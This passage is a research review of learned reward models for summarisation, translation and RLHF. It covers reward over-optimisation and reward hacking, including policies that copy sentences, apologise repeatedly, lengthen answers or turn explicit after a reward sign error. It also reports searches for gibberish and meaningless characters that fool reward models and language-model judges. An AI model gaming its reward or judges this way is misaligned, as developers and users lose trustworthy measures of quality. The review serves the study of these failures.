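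The table gives summary-level correlations with the human ratings. For the learned rewards, these are averages over five held-out fifths of the data. Böhm and colleagues called a summary "good" if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five summaries for its article. The last column shows the share of summaries classed as good by each score that met this standard.

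| Score | Needs a reference | Spearman | Pearson | Picks that were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 0.304 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.259 | 0.278 | 41% |
| METEOR | Yes | 0.305 | 0.285 | 41% |
| Similarity of BERT vectors | Yes | 0.312 | 0.335 | 44% |
| Peyrard and Gurevych's features, regression | No | 0.177 | 0.189 | 27% |
| Smaller neural encoder, preference loss | No | 0.318 | 0.335 | 48% |
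| BERT encoder, regression loss | No | 0.487 | 0.526 | 54% |
| BERT encoder, preference loss | No | 0.505 | 0.531 | 56% |

Barring ties, at most two of the five summaries for an article could be good. Choosing at random would therefore pick a good one at most 40 per cent of the time, and ROUGE may have done little better than chance.

The learned reward needed both the ratings and BERT. A smaller encoder fitted to the ratings did only about as well as ROUGE-1, and comparing BERT's vectors for the summary and the reference, without the ratings, gave 0.312. Böhm and colleagues kept BERT fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, because they considered 2,500 summaries too few to adjust BERT itself.

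As with ADEM, some of the 0.505 could come from recognising which system had written a summary, and Böhm and colleagues did not check this by leaving a system out. The comparison with ROUGE is also complicated because one of the five summaries is the reference itself. If the researchers included it when testing ROUGE, it would have received a perfect score however people rated it.

### Whether a good reward must be a good metric

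Böhm and colleagues argued that a good reward need not be a good evaluation metric. A reward mainly has to separate the best summaries from mediocre and bad ones, and developers can build it for a single task. A metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality and work across different summary types and genres.

The argument is right that a reward's accuracy matters most on high-scoring texts, because those are mostly what the policy produces during optimisation. Misranking two terrible summaries does little harm once the policy writes neither. A reward for news summaries also doesn't need to work on scientific papers.

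However, training can lead a policy to produce text that no existing system would write, and a metric rarely has to score such text. "The best summaries" in the ratings were only the best of five, and a policy may go well beyond them. A reward could satisfy Böhm and colleagues' description on the rated sample and still fail as ROUGE did for Paulus and colleagues. The reward may be easier to build than a general metric, but only if something keeps the policy near the kind of text people have rated.

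### What people thought of the trained summarisers

Böhm and colleagues used the BERT reward with preference loss to train two systems. One of them, NeuralTD, builds a summary by selecting whole sentences from an article. It trains a new policy for each article, using a network that estimates how good a partial summary is likely to become. At each step, it is more likely to add a sentence that gives the draft a high estimate, and it receives the learned reward once the summary is complete.

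The other system, ExtAbsRL, came from Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*. One network selects sentences and another rephrases them. The original system used ROUGE to reward the choice of each sentence. Böhm and colleagues instead rewarded each choice with

R(summary with the new sentence) − R(summary without it)

Over the whole summary, these differences sum to R(final summary) − R(empty summary), so adding more sentences does not in itself increase the total. The system also received the learned reward for the finished summary.

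People rated the results from 1 to 3. For extracted summaries, five people rated 30 articles. For rephrased summaries, three people rated 20.

| Kind of summary | System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating | Rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted | NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70% |
| Extracted | Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33% |
| Extracted | ExtAbsRL without rephrasing | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 7% |
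| Rephrased | ExtAbsRL | Learned | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Rephrased | ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |

(The percentages for extracted summaries add up to more than 100 because of ties.)

For extracted summaries, the human ranking is the exact reverse of the ROUGE ranking. Böhm and colleagues suggested that ExtAbsRL owed its high ROUGE score to length, since its summaries averaged 94.5 tokens and the others about 84. They also noted that four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, and that these four had an average human rating of only 1.2. Repetition explains little of the gap in human ratings, though, because leaving out those four would raise the system's average only from 1.66 to about 1.73.

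The comparison of rephrased summaries is better evidence for the learned reward because both sides use the same basic system. The version with the learned reward won on 15 of the 20 articles, lost on three and tied on two. If each win were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Two of its summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with six from the other version. With only 20 articles and three raters, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but its direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

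In the comparison of extractive summaries, NeuralTD, Refresh and ExtAbsRL differ in more than their rewards. For example, only NeuralTD trains a policy on the article it is about to summarise. The test was still demanding because all four neural systems in the rated sample wrote their own sentences, so the reward had to judge extracts without having trained on summaries from any extractive system. People liked the resulting extracts, which is better evidence of generalisation than the correlation of 0.505.

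Böhm and colleagues described their method as learning from only 2,500 human ratings, whereas supervised systems need 287,000 articles with reference summaries. Each of the 2,500 ratings was an average of five people's opinions, so the true number is about 12,500, which is still small. But only NeuralTD benefits fully from the smaller data requirement, because ExtAbsRL's rephrasing network still needed supervised training.

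### What the summarisers could not do

Both policies could only select sentences. NeuralTD copied the selected sentences, while ExtAbsRL rephrased them with a second network that had supervised training and was not updated by the reward. Neither policy could therefore learn to produce meaningless strings of words that earned a high reward, even if such strings existed.

The drawback of this protection was that the learned reward could not train the rephrasing network to avoid mistakes. In one article, Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather had arrived late for a workout, but the rephrased summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. At most, the reward could steer the selection away from sentences that the network tended to distort.

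Böhm and colleagues also capped the length of ExtAbsRL's summaries by making it stop adding sentences once a summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, about the length the original system produced. A reward that favoured long summaries therefore could not have made them much longer than that. The cap required the reference's length, although the reward itself was reference-free.

NeuralTD's reward included a bonus of 0.5 for every sentence it took from the article's first three. Böhm and colleagues tried bonuses between 0.1 and 0.9 and chose 0.5 after reading the summaries. News stories usually put the main facts first, and taking the first three sentences is a strong method, with a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2 in the results that Paulus and colleagues list. NeuralTD scored 39.6. Nobody asked people to rate the first three sentences alone, or NeuralTD with the bonus but without the learned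 reward, so the bonus could account for much of its success.

This doubt is weaker for ExtAbsRL. Chen and Bansal report that rephrasing the first three sentences of each article scored 37.37 on ROUGE-1. The version with the learned reward scored 39.2, so it had apparently learned to do more than pick the opening.

A policy restricted to existing sentences can still produce poor summaries, as Peyrard and Gurevych had found when they used a search to select sentences that scored well on their Pyramid model. Böhm and colleagues had a more accurate reward and a smaller search, over one article at a time instead of ten. They rated only the finished systems, so it is unclear whether quality was still rising when they stopped training.

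### Rewards learned from preferences and from ROUGE

Yang Gao, a co-author of the Böhm study, had already worked on learned rewards for sentence selection. (He is not the Gao of the 2022 study of over-optimisation.) Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, wanted to tailor a summary of about ten articles to one user. Earlier interactive methods trained the policy directly on the user's choices and needed hundreds of thousands of them. APRIL learns a reward first:

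1. The user sees two possible summaries and picks the better one.
2. The system fits a linear score to these choices, with the same kind of preference loss that Böhm and colleagues later used.
3. After the last choice, a policy trains on the learned score, which can supply any number of rewards without asking the user again.

The reward is the share of all possible summaries that score lower than the one the policy chose. It lies between 0 and 1, so one extremely high score cannot dominate training the way it could with ADEM's unlimited scale. But if a bad summary ranks first, training will still push the policy towards it.

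Gao and colleagues compared ways of choosing the pairs with limits of 10 and 100 questions. Their simulated users preferred summaries with higher ROUGE scores but sometimes made mistakes; in one version, they chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. APRIL did better than the earlier method with both simulated and real users. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), a longer study, added neural reinforcement learning and again reported better results with real users.

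APRIL asks users about the summaries it is least certain of. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, pointed out that this wastes questions on mediocre candidates, whose exact order doesn't matter. Their method asks about candidates that might be better than the best one found so far. For a candidate a and current best b, it estimates the average of

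max(0, quality of a − quality of b)

taking into account how uncertain both qualities are. The rewards it learned led to better summaries than earlier interactive methods. The approach also puts human judgement where an optimiser is likely to end up. If the model overrates a summary, that summary is more likely to come up for comparison, and the user can reject it.

In the same year, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, fitted a reward to ROUGE instead of human choices. Computing ROUGE requires a reference summary, which new articles don't have. Their system, RELIS, therefore learns to predict ROUGE-based scores from the articles and the summary alone, then trains a policy on that prediction for each new set of articles.

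For training, they drew 3,000 random selections of sentences for each set of articles. These resemble what an untrained policy might try, so they covered poor summaries much better than the output of finished systems would. The learned reward had Spearman correlations of 0.56 to 0.62 with the true scores on new topics. With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, the learned reward led to a ROUGE-2 score of 10.73 on the 2004 test set, compared with 8.64 for an earlier hand-made reward called REAPER. But REAPER was a weak baseline, since its correlation with the true scores on that set was only 0.37, compared with 0.57 for JS divergence from the source articles and 0.62 for the learned reward. The researchers did not report results for a policy trained on the divergence. The experiment shows that a policy can raise ROUGE through a learned approximation of it, but because people did not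 rate any of the summaries, it does not show whether readers would notice a difference.

Gao and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the policy's summaries can rank below the true best on average. Suppose the learned reward places every summary within ε positions of its true rank, and the policy trained by reinforcement learning produces summaries that are on average within δ positions of the top of the learned ranking. Those summaries are then on average at most ε + δ positions below the true best. With 1,000 possible summaries, ε = 50 and perfect optimisation, the chosen summary must be among the best 51.

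The condition covers every possible summary, including ones that no sample contains. If the reward ranks the worst of the 1,000 summaries first and the other 999 in the correct order, the correlation is still above 0.99, but ε is 999 and the guarantee rules nothing out. A developer therefore can't tell from a high correlation whether the guarantee applies.

### Learning to translate from noisy ratings

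Translation researchers had a more immediate worry, which was whether human ratings were too noisy to learn from at all. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested this without collecting new ratings. They took the BLEU score of each translation as its true quality and distorted it in three ways before using it as the reward:

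- rounding it to a few levels, like a star rating
- adding random noise
- raising it to a power, which imitates harsh or generous raters

They matched the noise to real crowd ratings of 7,200 translations. In those ratings, a translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person.

With undistorted rewards, one pass of training raised the average sentence-level BLEU score by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English. Rounding the rewards to six or more levels made no difference, and rounding them to 0 or 1 still gave a gain of at least a point. Noise comparable to that in human ratings reduced the gains by about 30 per cent. Most harsh or generous scales reduced the gains by less than 10 per cent, because they keep translations in the same order. The harshest scale raised scores to the fourth power, which turns 0.3 into 0.008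 and leaves the policy little to learn from.

These results are encouraging about noisy raters but provide little evidence about faulty evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues drew fresh noise for every rating, so the errors tend to cancel out, and a policy cannot exploit them for long. Over 100 ratings, the average error shrinks to about a tenth of a single rating's error. A learned reward makes the same error on the same text every time, so a policy can learn to repeat a phrase that the reward always overrates.

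In an earlier project, Julia Kreutzer and others trained a translation system on about 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop. They attributed the disappointing results to unreliable ratings. A later review, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), cites this as a case where noise prevented learning completely.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, therefore collected more careful ratings. Sixteen students rated 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters was low for both tasks, with a Krippendorff's α (read like kappa) of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for each person's tendency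 to rate high or low raised α for ratings to 0.28.

They fitted a neural reward estimator to each kind of judgement, using a squared-error loss for the ratings and a preference loss for the comparisons. To avoid overfitting, they used other translations, scored by BLEU, for 80 per cent of the training. They tested the estimators against TER, which measures the editing needed to turn a translation into the reference, so a good estimator correlates negatively with it. The Spearman correlation was −0.22 for the estimator fitted to ratings and −0.13 for the one fitted to comparisons.

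Even these weak estimators improved a general translation system when it trained on them for TED talks.

| Source of the reward | BLEU after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| The human ratings themselves, without an estimator | 27.5 |
| Estimator fitted to human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Estimator fitted to human ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator fitted to BLEU scores of the same 800 translations | 28.2 |
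| Direct comparison with a reference for every new translation | 32.5 |

The estimator helped more than the ratings alone because it could score new translations. Replacing human ratings with noise-free BLEU scores hardly improved it, so rating noise was probably not its main limitation. This conclusion is less certain because every estimator had also trained on extra translations scored with BLEU. Kreutzer and colleagues did not report results for an estimator trained only on those extra translations, which might have done nearly as well. They also measured the gains only with BLEU and similar metrics, not with human ratings.

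Kreutzer and colleagues found that ratings worked better than comparisons, whereas Böhm and colleagues found a small advantage for the preference loss. An important difference is that Kreutzer and colleagues asked people to compare translations directly, while Böhm and colleagues derived their preferences from averaged ratings.

Kreutzer and colleagues kept the policy close to its starting point to avoid translations that "lie far outside the training domain of the reward estimator". Their main tool was the sampling temperature, which they set to 0.5. This squares each word's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the policy tries unusual words less often. The researchers also used separate development data to decide when to stop training.

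### How much freedom each policy had

An extractive summariser can choose three sentences from a 30-sentence article in 4,060 ways. The sets of articles in the 2004 summarisation data average 265 sentences, which allows about 200 million choices of four sentences. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that a translation system with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of 20 words. Almost all of those are gibberish, which an extractive summariser cannot produce because it copies whole sentences from its source.

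| System | What the policy could produce | Other restraints | How researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser trained only on ROUGE-L | Any words | Maximum length | People, who found it much less readable |
| NeuralTD with learned reward | Sentences from one article | Bonus for opening sentences | People, who preferred it to two other systems |
| ExtAbsRL with learned reward | Sentences from one article, reworded by a fixed network | Length cap | People, who preferred it to the ROUGE version |
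| APRIL | Sentences from about ten articles | 100-word limit | ROUGE and real users, who both favoured it |
| RELIS | Sentences from about ten articles | 100-word limit | ROUGE only |
| Translator with learned reward | Any words | Low temperature, early stopping | BLEU and similar metrics only |

No system in the table combines free choice of words, a reward fitted to human ratings, and human judgement of the outcome. The summarisers that people liked could not choose their words freely. The translator had that freedom and improved on the available measures, but those measures could have missed the kind of damage that ROUGE missed in the summaries by Paulus and colleagues.

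In principle, the translator and Blenderbot were similarly free to change during training, yet Blenderbot ended up repeating itself. Deriu and colleagues deliberately kept the run with the highest reward, while Kreutzer and colleagues could use development data to detect when training was doing harm. Kreutzer and colleagues found that temperature and learning rate mattered more than any other settings and tuned both on those data. They published results only for the temperature they chose, so it is unknown how far the translator could have moved before pursuing the reward made its translations worse.

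## Later measurements with reward models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) filled the gap left by the earlier summarisation and translation systems. Its policy could write any text, its reward came from human choices, and people judged the results.

### A reward model made from the language model

Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web pages. They used one copy as the policy and another, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, as the reward model. Training on the human choices could adjust all 774 million weights of the reward model, whereas training on ratings had adjusted only 5,000 weights in ADEM.

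Labellers saw four outputs for the same input and picked the best. Training raised the probability that the reward model gave to each pick,

P(labeller picks output b) = exp(r_b) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

where r₁ to r₄ are the rewards of the four outputs. With two outputs, this is the preference formula that Böhm and colleagues used in the same year.

For summarisation, labellers kept comparing the policy's newest outputs during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the choices collected so far, so that it kept learning about the kind of text the policy was currently writing. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts, by 64 to 36 per cent, to those of a policy whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the starting model's output. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single run of each kind and training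 runs varied a good deal. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story cheerfully or vividly, collecting new comparisons during training made no difference.

### The penalty for drifting

The third change was a penalty on the distance between the policy and the original language model, which Ziegler and colleagues took from work by Natasha Jaques and others. If ρ(y) is the probability that the original model writes output y, and π(y) is the probability that the policy now writes it, training maximises

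reward in training = r(y) − β × log[π(y) / ρ(y)]

Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the original model.

The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into one stock sentence. Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 0.1. The original model then writes the whole sentence with probability 0.1²⁰, and a policy that always writes it receives a penalty of β × log(10²⁰) ≈ 46β. For news summaries β was 0.1, so the penalty would be 4.6. The researchers had scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, so the collapse would increase the average reward minus penalty over the original model's only if the reward model scored that sentence more than 4.6 standard deviations above average.

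Without the penalty, a policy rewarded by a classifier that recognises positive product reviews wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The output was still gibberish with an entropy bonus, which Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke had used to prevent collapse in dialogue.

However, text can stay close to natural language and still be bad. In one training run, a coding error reversed the reward while the policy was still being trained to stay close to natural text. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only explicit text, in fluent language. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

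### Summarisers that learned to copy

The policy trained on 60,000 comparisons was free to write its own sentences, but it mostly copied them from the source.

| Training | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Ordinary training on reference summaries, then human comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

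Labellers preferred the top-row policy to the bottom-row one. They also preferred it to the human-written references 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries and said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is also much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is right, so labellers who mainly looked for copying could work quickly. The reward model may have predicted these labellers' choices very well. In that case the error was in the ratings, and testing the model against similar ratings would not reveal it. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61 per cent of the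 time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38 per cent of the time (46 per cent in the paper's main text), compared with 25 per cent by chance. The constant flow of new comparisons made quality control harder, and the researchers noticed the problem too late.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed the procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ryan Lowe, who had led the work on ADEM, was a co-author. The team collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, and answered their questions in a chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). The team also trained the policy on reference summaries, with ordinary supervised learning, before optimising it against the reward model.

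Copying was no longer the best way to earn a high reward. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's two-word runs that also occur in the source, in the same order. On Reddit posts, adding reinforcement learning to ordinary training lowered this share from 48.9 to 46.0 per cent for their larger policy and raised it slightly, from 49.0 to 53.3 per cent, for their smaller one. The better labelling may explain less of the change than it seems to, because Ziegler and colleagues had already cut copying on Reddit from 71 to 6 per cent just by starting with ordinary training.

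The 2020 study's results also partly supported the earlier labellers' judgments. Its labellers gave the first three sentences of a news story an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summary. The researchers read 20 cases where the gap was largest and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. This strengthens the doubt about NeuralTD's bonus for opening sentences, since people evidently like those sentences even when no learned reward is involved.

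We found no comparable figures for a 2025 or 2026 reward model, though they may exist. The evidence shows that copying decreased between 2019 and 2020, but not how much occurs now.

### People judge stronger and stronger optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how summary quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. They trained a series of policies on an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, using smaller and smaller drift penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human references.

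Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty shrank further, the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more, but people liked them less. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies used for the main results.

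This is direct evidence from human judges that raising a learned reward can first improve text and then damage it. The reward model was not obviously bad. A later version of the same size, trained on about a third more comparisons, agreed with a labeller on 66 per cent of pairs, while two labellers agreed with each other on 69 per cent.

ROUGE did worse under the same kind of optimization. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, using ROUGE for some batches and reward models for others. As the number of summaries grew, human preference peaked earlier with ROUGE and at a much lower level.

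The table shows that the final reward model still performed well on text from its own policy. Each figure is the share of pairs on which the two judges preferred the same summary, so chance agreement is 50 per cent.

| Source of the summaries | Two labellers | Larger reward model and a labeller | ROUGE and a labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, ordinary training | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
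| Larger model, ordinary training | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Larger model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

After reinforcement learning, people found the summaries harder to tell apart, and ROUGE's agreement with their preferences fell to chance. This fits Peyrard's 2019 argument that scores stop being informative among the best summaries. The reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as a second labeller did. But that policy had stopped at a divergence of 14, and the table doesn't cover text from policies that diverged further.

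### A large model in place of the raters

Human ratings are too expensive to trace such a curve in detail. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, built earlier for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth of them, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which cost almost nothing.

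They used two methods. One was best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Its KL divergence from the original policy can be calculated exactly, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning without a drift penalty. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

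reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty.)

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), and the gain vanishes at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. The gain would vanish at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion responses. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times that distance.

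Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula predicted the gold scores well, which is much stronger evidence for it than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

Larger proxies could be optimised further before quality declined. β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and with α unchanged, halving β doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the gain at that peak. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers had expected a stronger policy to exploit the proxy faster, though they tested only two policy sizes.

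The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It made the policy stop changing sooner, much as ending the training early would. This suggests that a penalty might only have delayed Blenderbot's collapse into stock phrases, though Gao and colleagues warned that the finding could depend heavily on their training settings. A delay is still useful if developers know when to stop training, but they need fresh human judgements to know that.

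They also worked out what retraining the reward model might achieve. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same throughout, the total gain becomes

k × (d/k) × [α − β × log(d/k)] = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The extra term, βd × log k, grows more slowly as k increases. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. This is a prediction from the fitted curve and was not tested, but the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same pattern, reporting that repeated retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

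The main weakness of the 2022 study is that the gold model, which stood in for human judgment, and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have made the same errors. If so, a policy that exploited a shared error would score well on both, and the experiment would underestimate the damage. The setup also leaves out errors in the human ratings, such as those made by labellers who took the shortcut of rewarding copying. The shape of the curve still matches what Stiennon and colleagues found with human raters.

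### Over-optimisation in 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with current models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for this relationship.

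They proved an upper limit in a simplified model, where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. A policy that moves further than the data support gains nothing in this model, and with an imperfect proxy it risks losing quality. If σ is 1 and p is 0.001, the limit is about 3.6 with 300,000 comparisons and about 4.2 with 3 million, an increase of 17 per cent.

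The experiment increased M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gold score that each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern remained when about a third of the labels were reversed at random to imitate disagreement among raters.

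Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They used no human raters and trained no policy. Their "policy" was a reweighting of stored responses from the original model, and those responses cannot include the strange text that a policy might learn to write over a long training run.

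Two other studies from 2026 did train policies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) derived the reward from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score rose to 31.2 per cent by about step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. By step 600 the gap between the two had grown from 29 to 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28 per cent, about 3 points below its peak. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

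*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a larger failure in a model trained for legal reasoning. The model's proxy reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only four. This is evidence about optimising a proxy in general, not specifically about learned reward models.

The legal study also shows why developers can't judge quality from the KL divergence alone. Accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50 to 44 to 33 per cent over three early checkpoints, while the recorded divergence stayed below 0.01. The divergences in the 2020 study were 14 and 18, but some of the difference may come from the units, since training software often reports an average per token. Gao and colleagues had already warned that a small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour.

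Many developers now use generative reward models, which write out a verdict, often after some reasoning, instead of outputting a number. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, models that reason first do better on validation tests than those that give only a verdict, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains on their verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers already distinguish accuracy on a fixed test from the quality of the trained policy. ADEM's developers had results only from fixed tests.

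### Stock phrases and long answers

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a modern case of the generic replies that Lowe and colleagues had warned about. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise repeatedly to get those scores, until the training run collapsed. The weakness therefore still occurs, though one case doesn't show how common it is.

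Making the reward model larger has not reliably removed such preferences. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where the question makes no sense. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about two times in three, and the larger one only one time in four. But when the two summaries were a post's title and the same title written twice, the larger model preferred the repeated title 42 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the smaller model.

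Length bias persists too, but towards long texts, whereas ADEM favoured short ones. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the reward model exaggerated the preference. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them, and then other people and the larger reward model chose between the old and new versions. When the edit made a summary longer, both chose the new version about 89 per cent of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still chose the new version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model did so only 66 per cent of the time (62.6 in the paper's main text). Length did not explain the policy's success, since people still preferred its summaries to the references about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length, down from about 70.

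Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In the 2026 legal study, answers grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon as accuracy fell.

### Unfamiliar text

Reward models have become much better at detecting some of the alterations that Sai and colleagues tried on ADEM. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But it scored the first three sentences of a post higher than a shuffled version of them only about 76 per cent of the time.

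However, *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models still became substantially less accurate when it changed benchmark questions in ways that should not affect which response is better. On some changes, they did significantly worse than chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, including to other kinds of change. Using this model for alignment also produced better text, which won up to 59 per cent of comparisons with text obtained using a standard reward model.

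*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme recent result. The researchers ran two automated searches for meaningless text that would get high scores from a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public comparison of reward models.

| Text being scored | Average reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
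| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.78 | 100% |

A developer who tested this model on random tokens would have concluded that it recognises nonsense. That is progress since 2019, when AutoJudge gave high scores to empty replies. But the searches found other nonsense on which the model fails badly and which random sampling would almost never produce, so the weakness persists for text far from the training data.

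Zhang and colleagues' results mean that the reward model itself provides no protection against gibberish. An ordinary training run wouldn't necessarily end in gibberish, though, because it includes a drift penalty, which their searches did not. The penalty keeps the policy close to a fluent language model, so it would be large for such text.

Language-model judges, which developers ask to grade a response directly, have similar faults. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which a few meaningless characters were enough to get a poor answer a high grade. In others, judges comparing two responses changed their verdict when the responses swapped places.

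Failing to find such text is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Kwa and colleagues found little in Starling, but they used a different kind of search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) shows the weakness of such evidence in retrievers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. One defence against altered passages looked fairly strong in the standard test, but much of its protection disappeared when the researchers let the search try more variants and go deeper.
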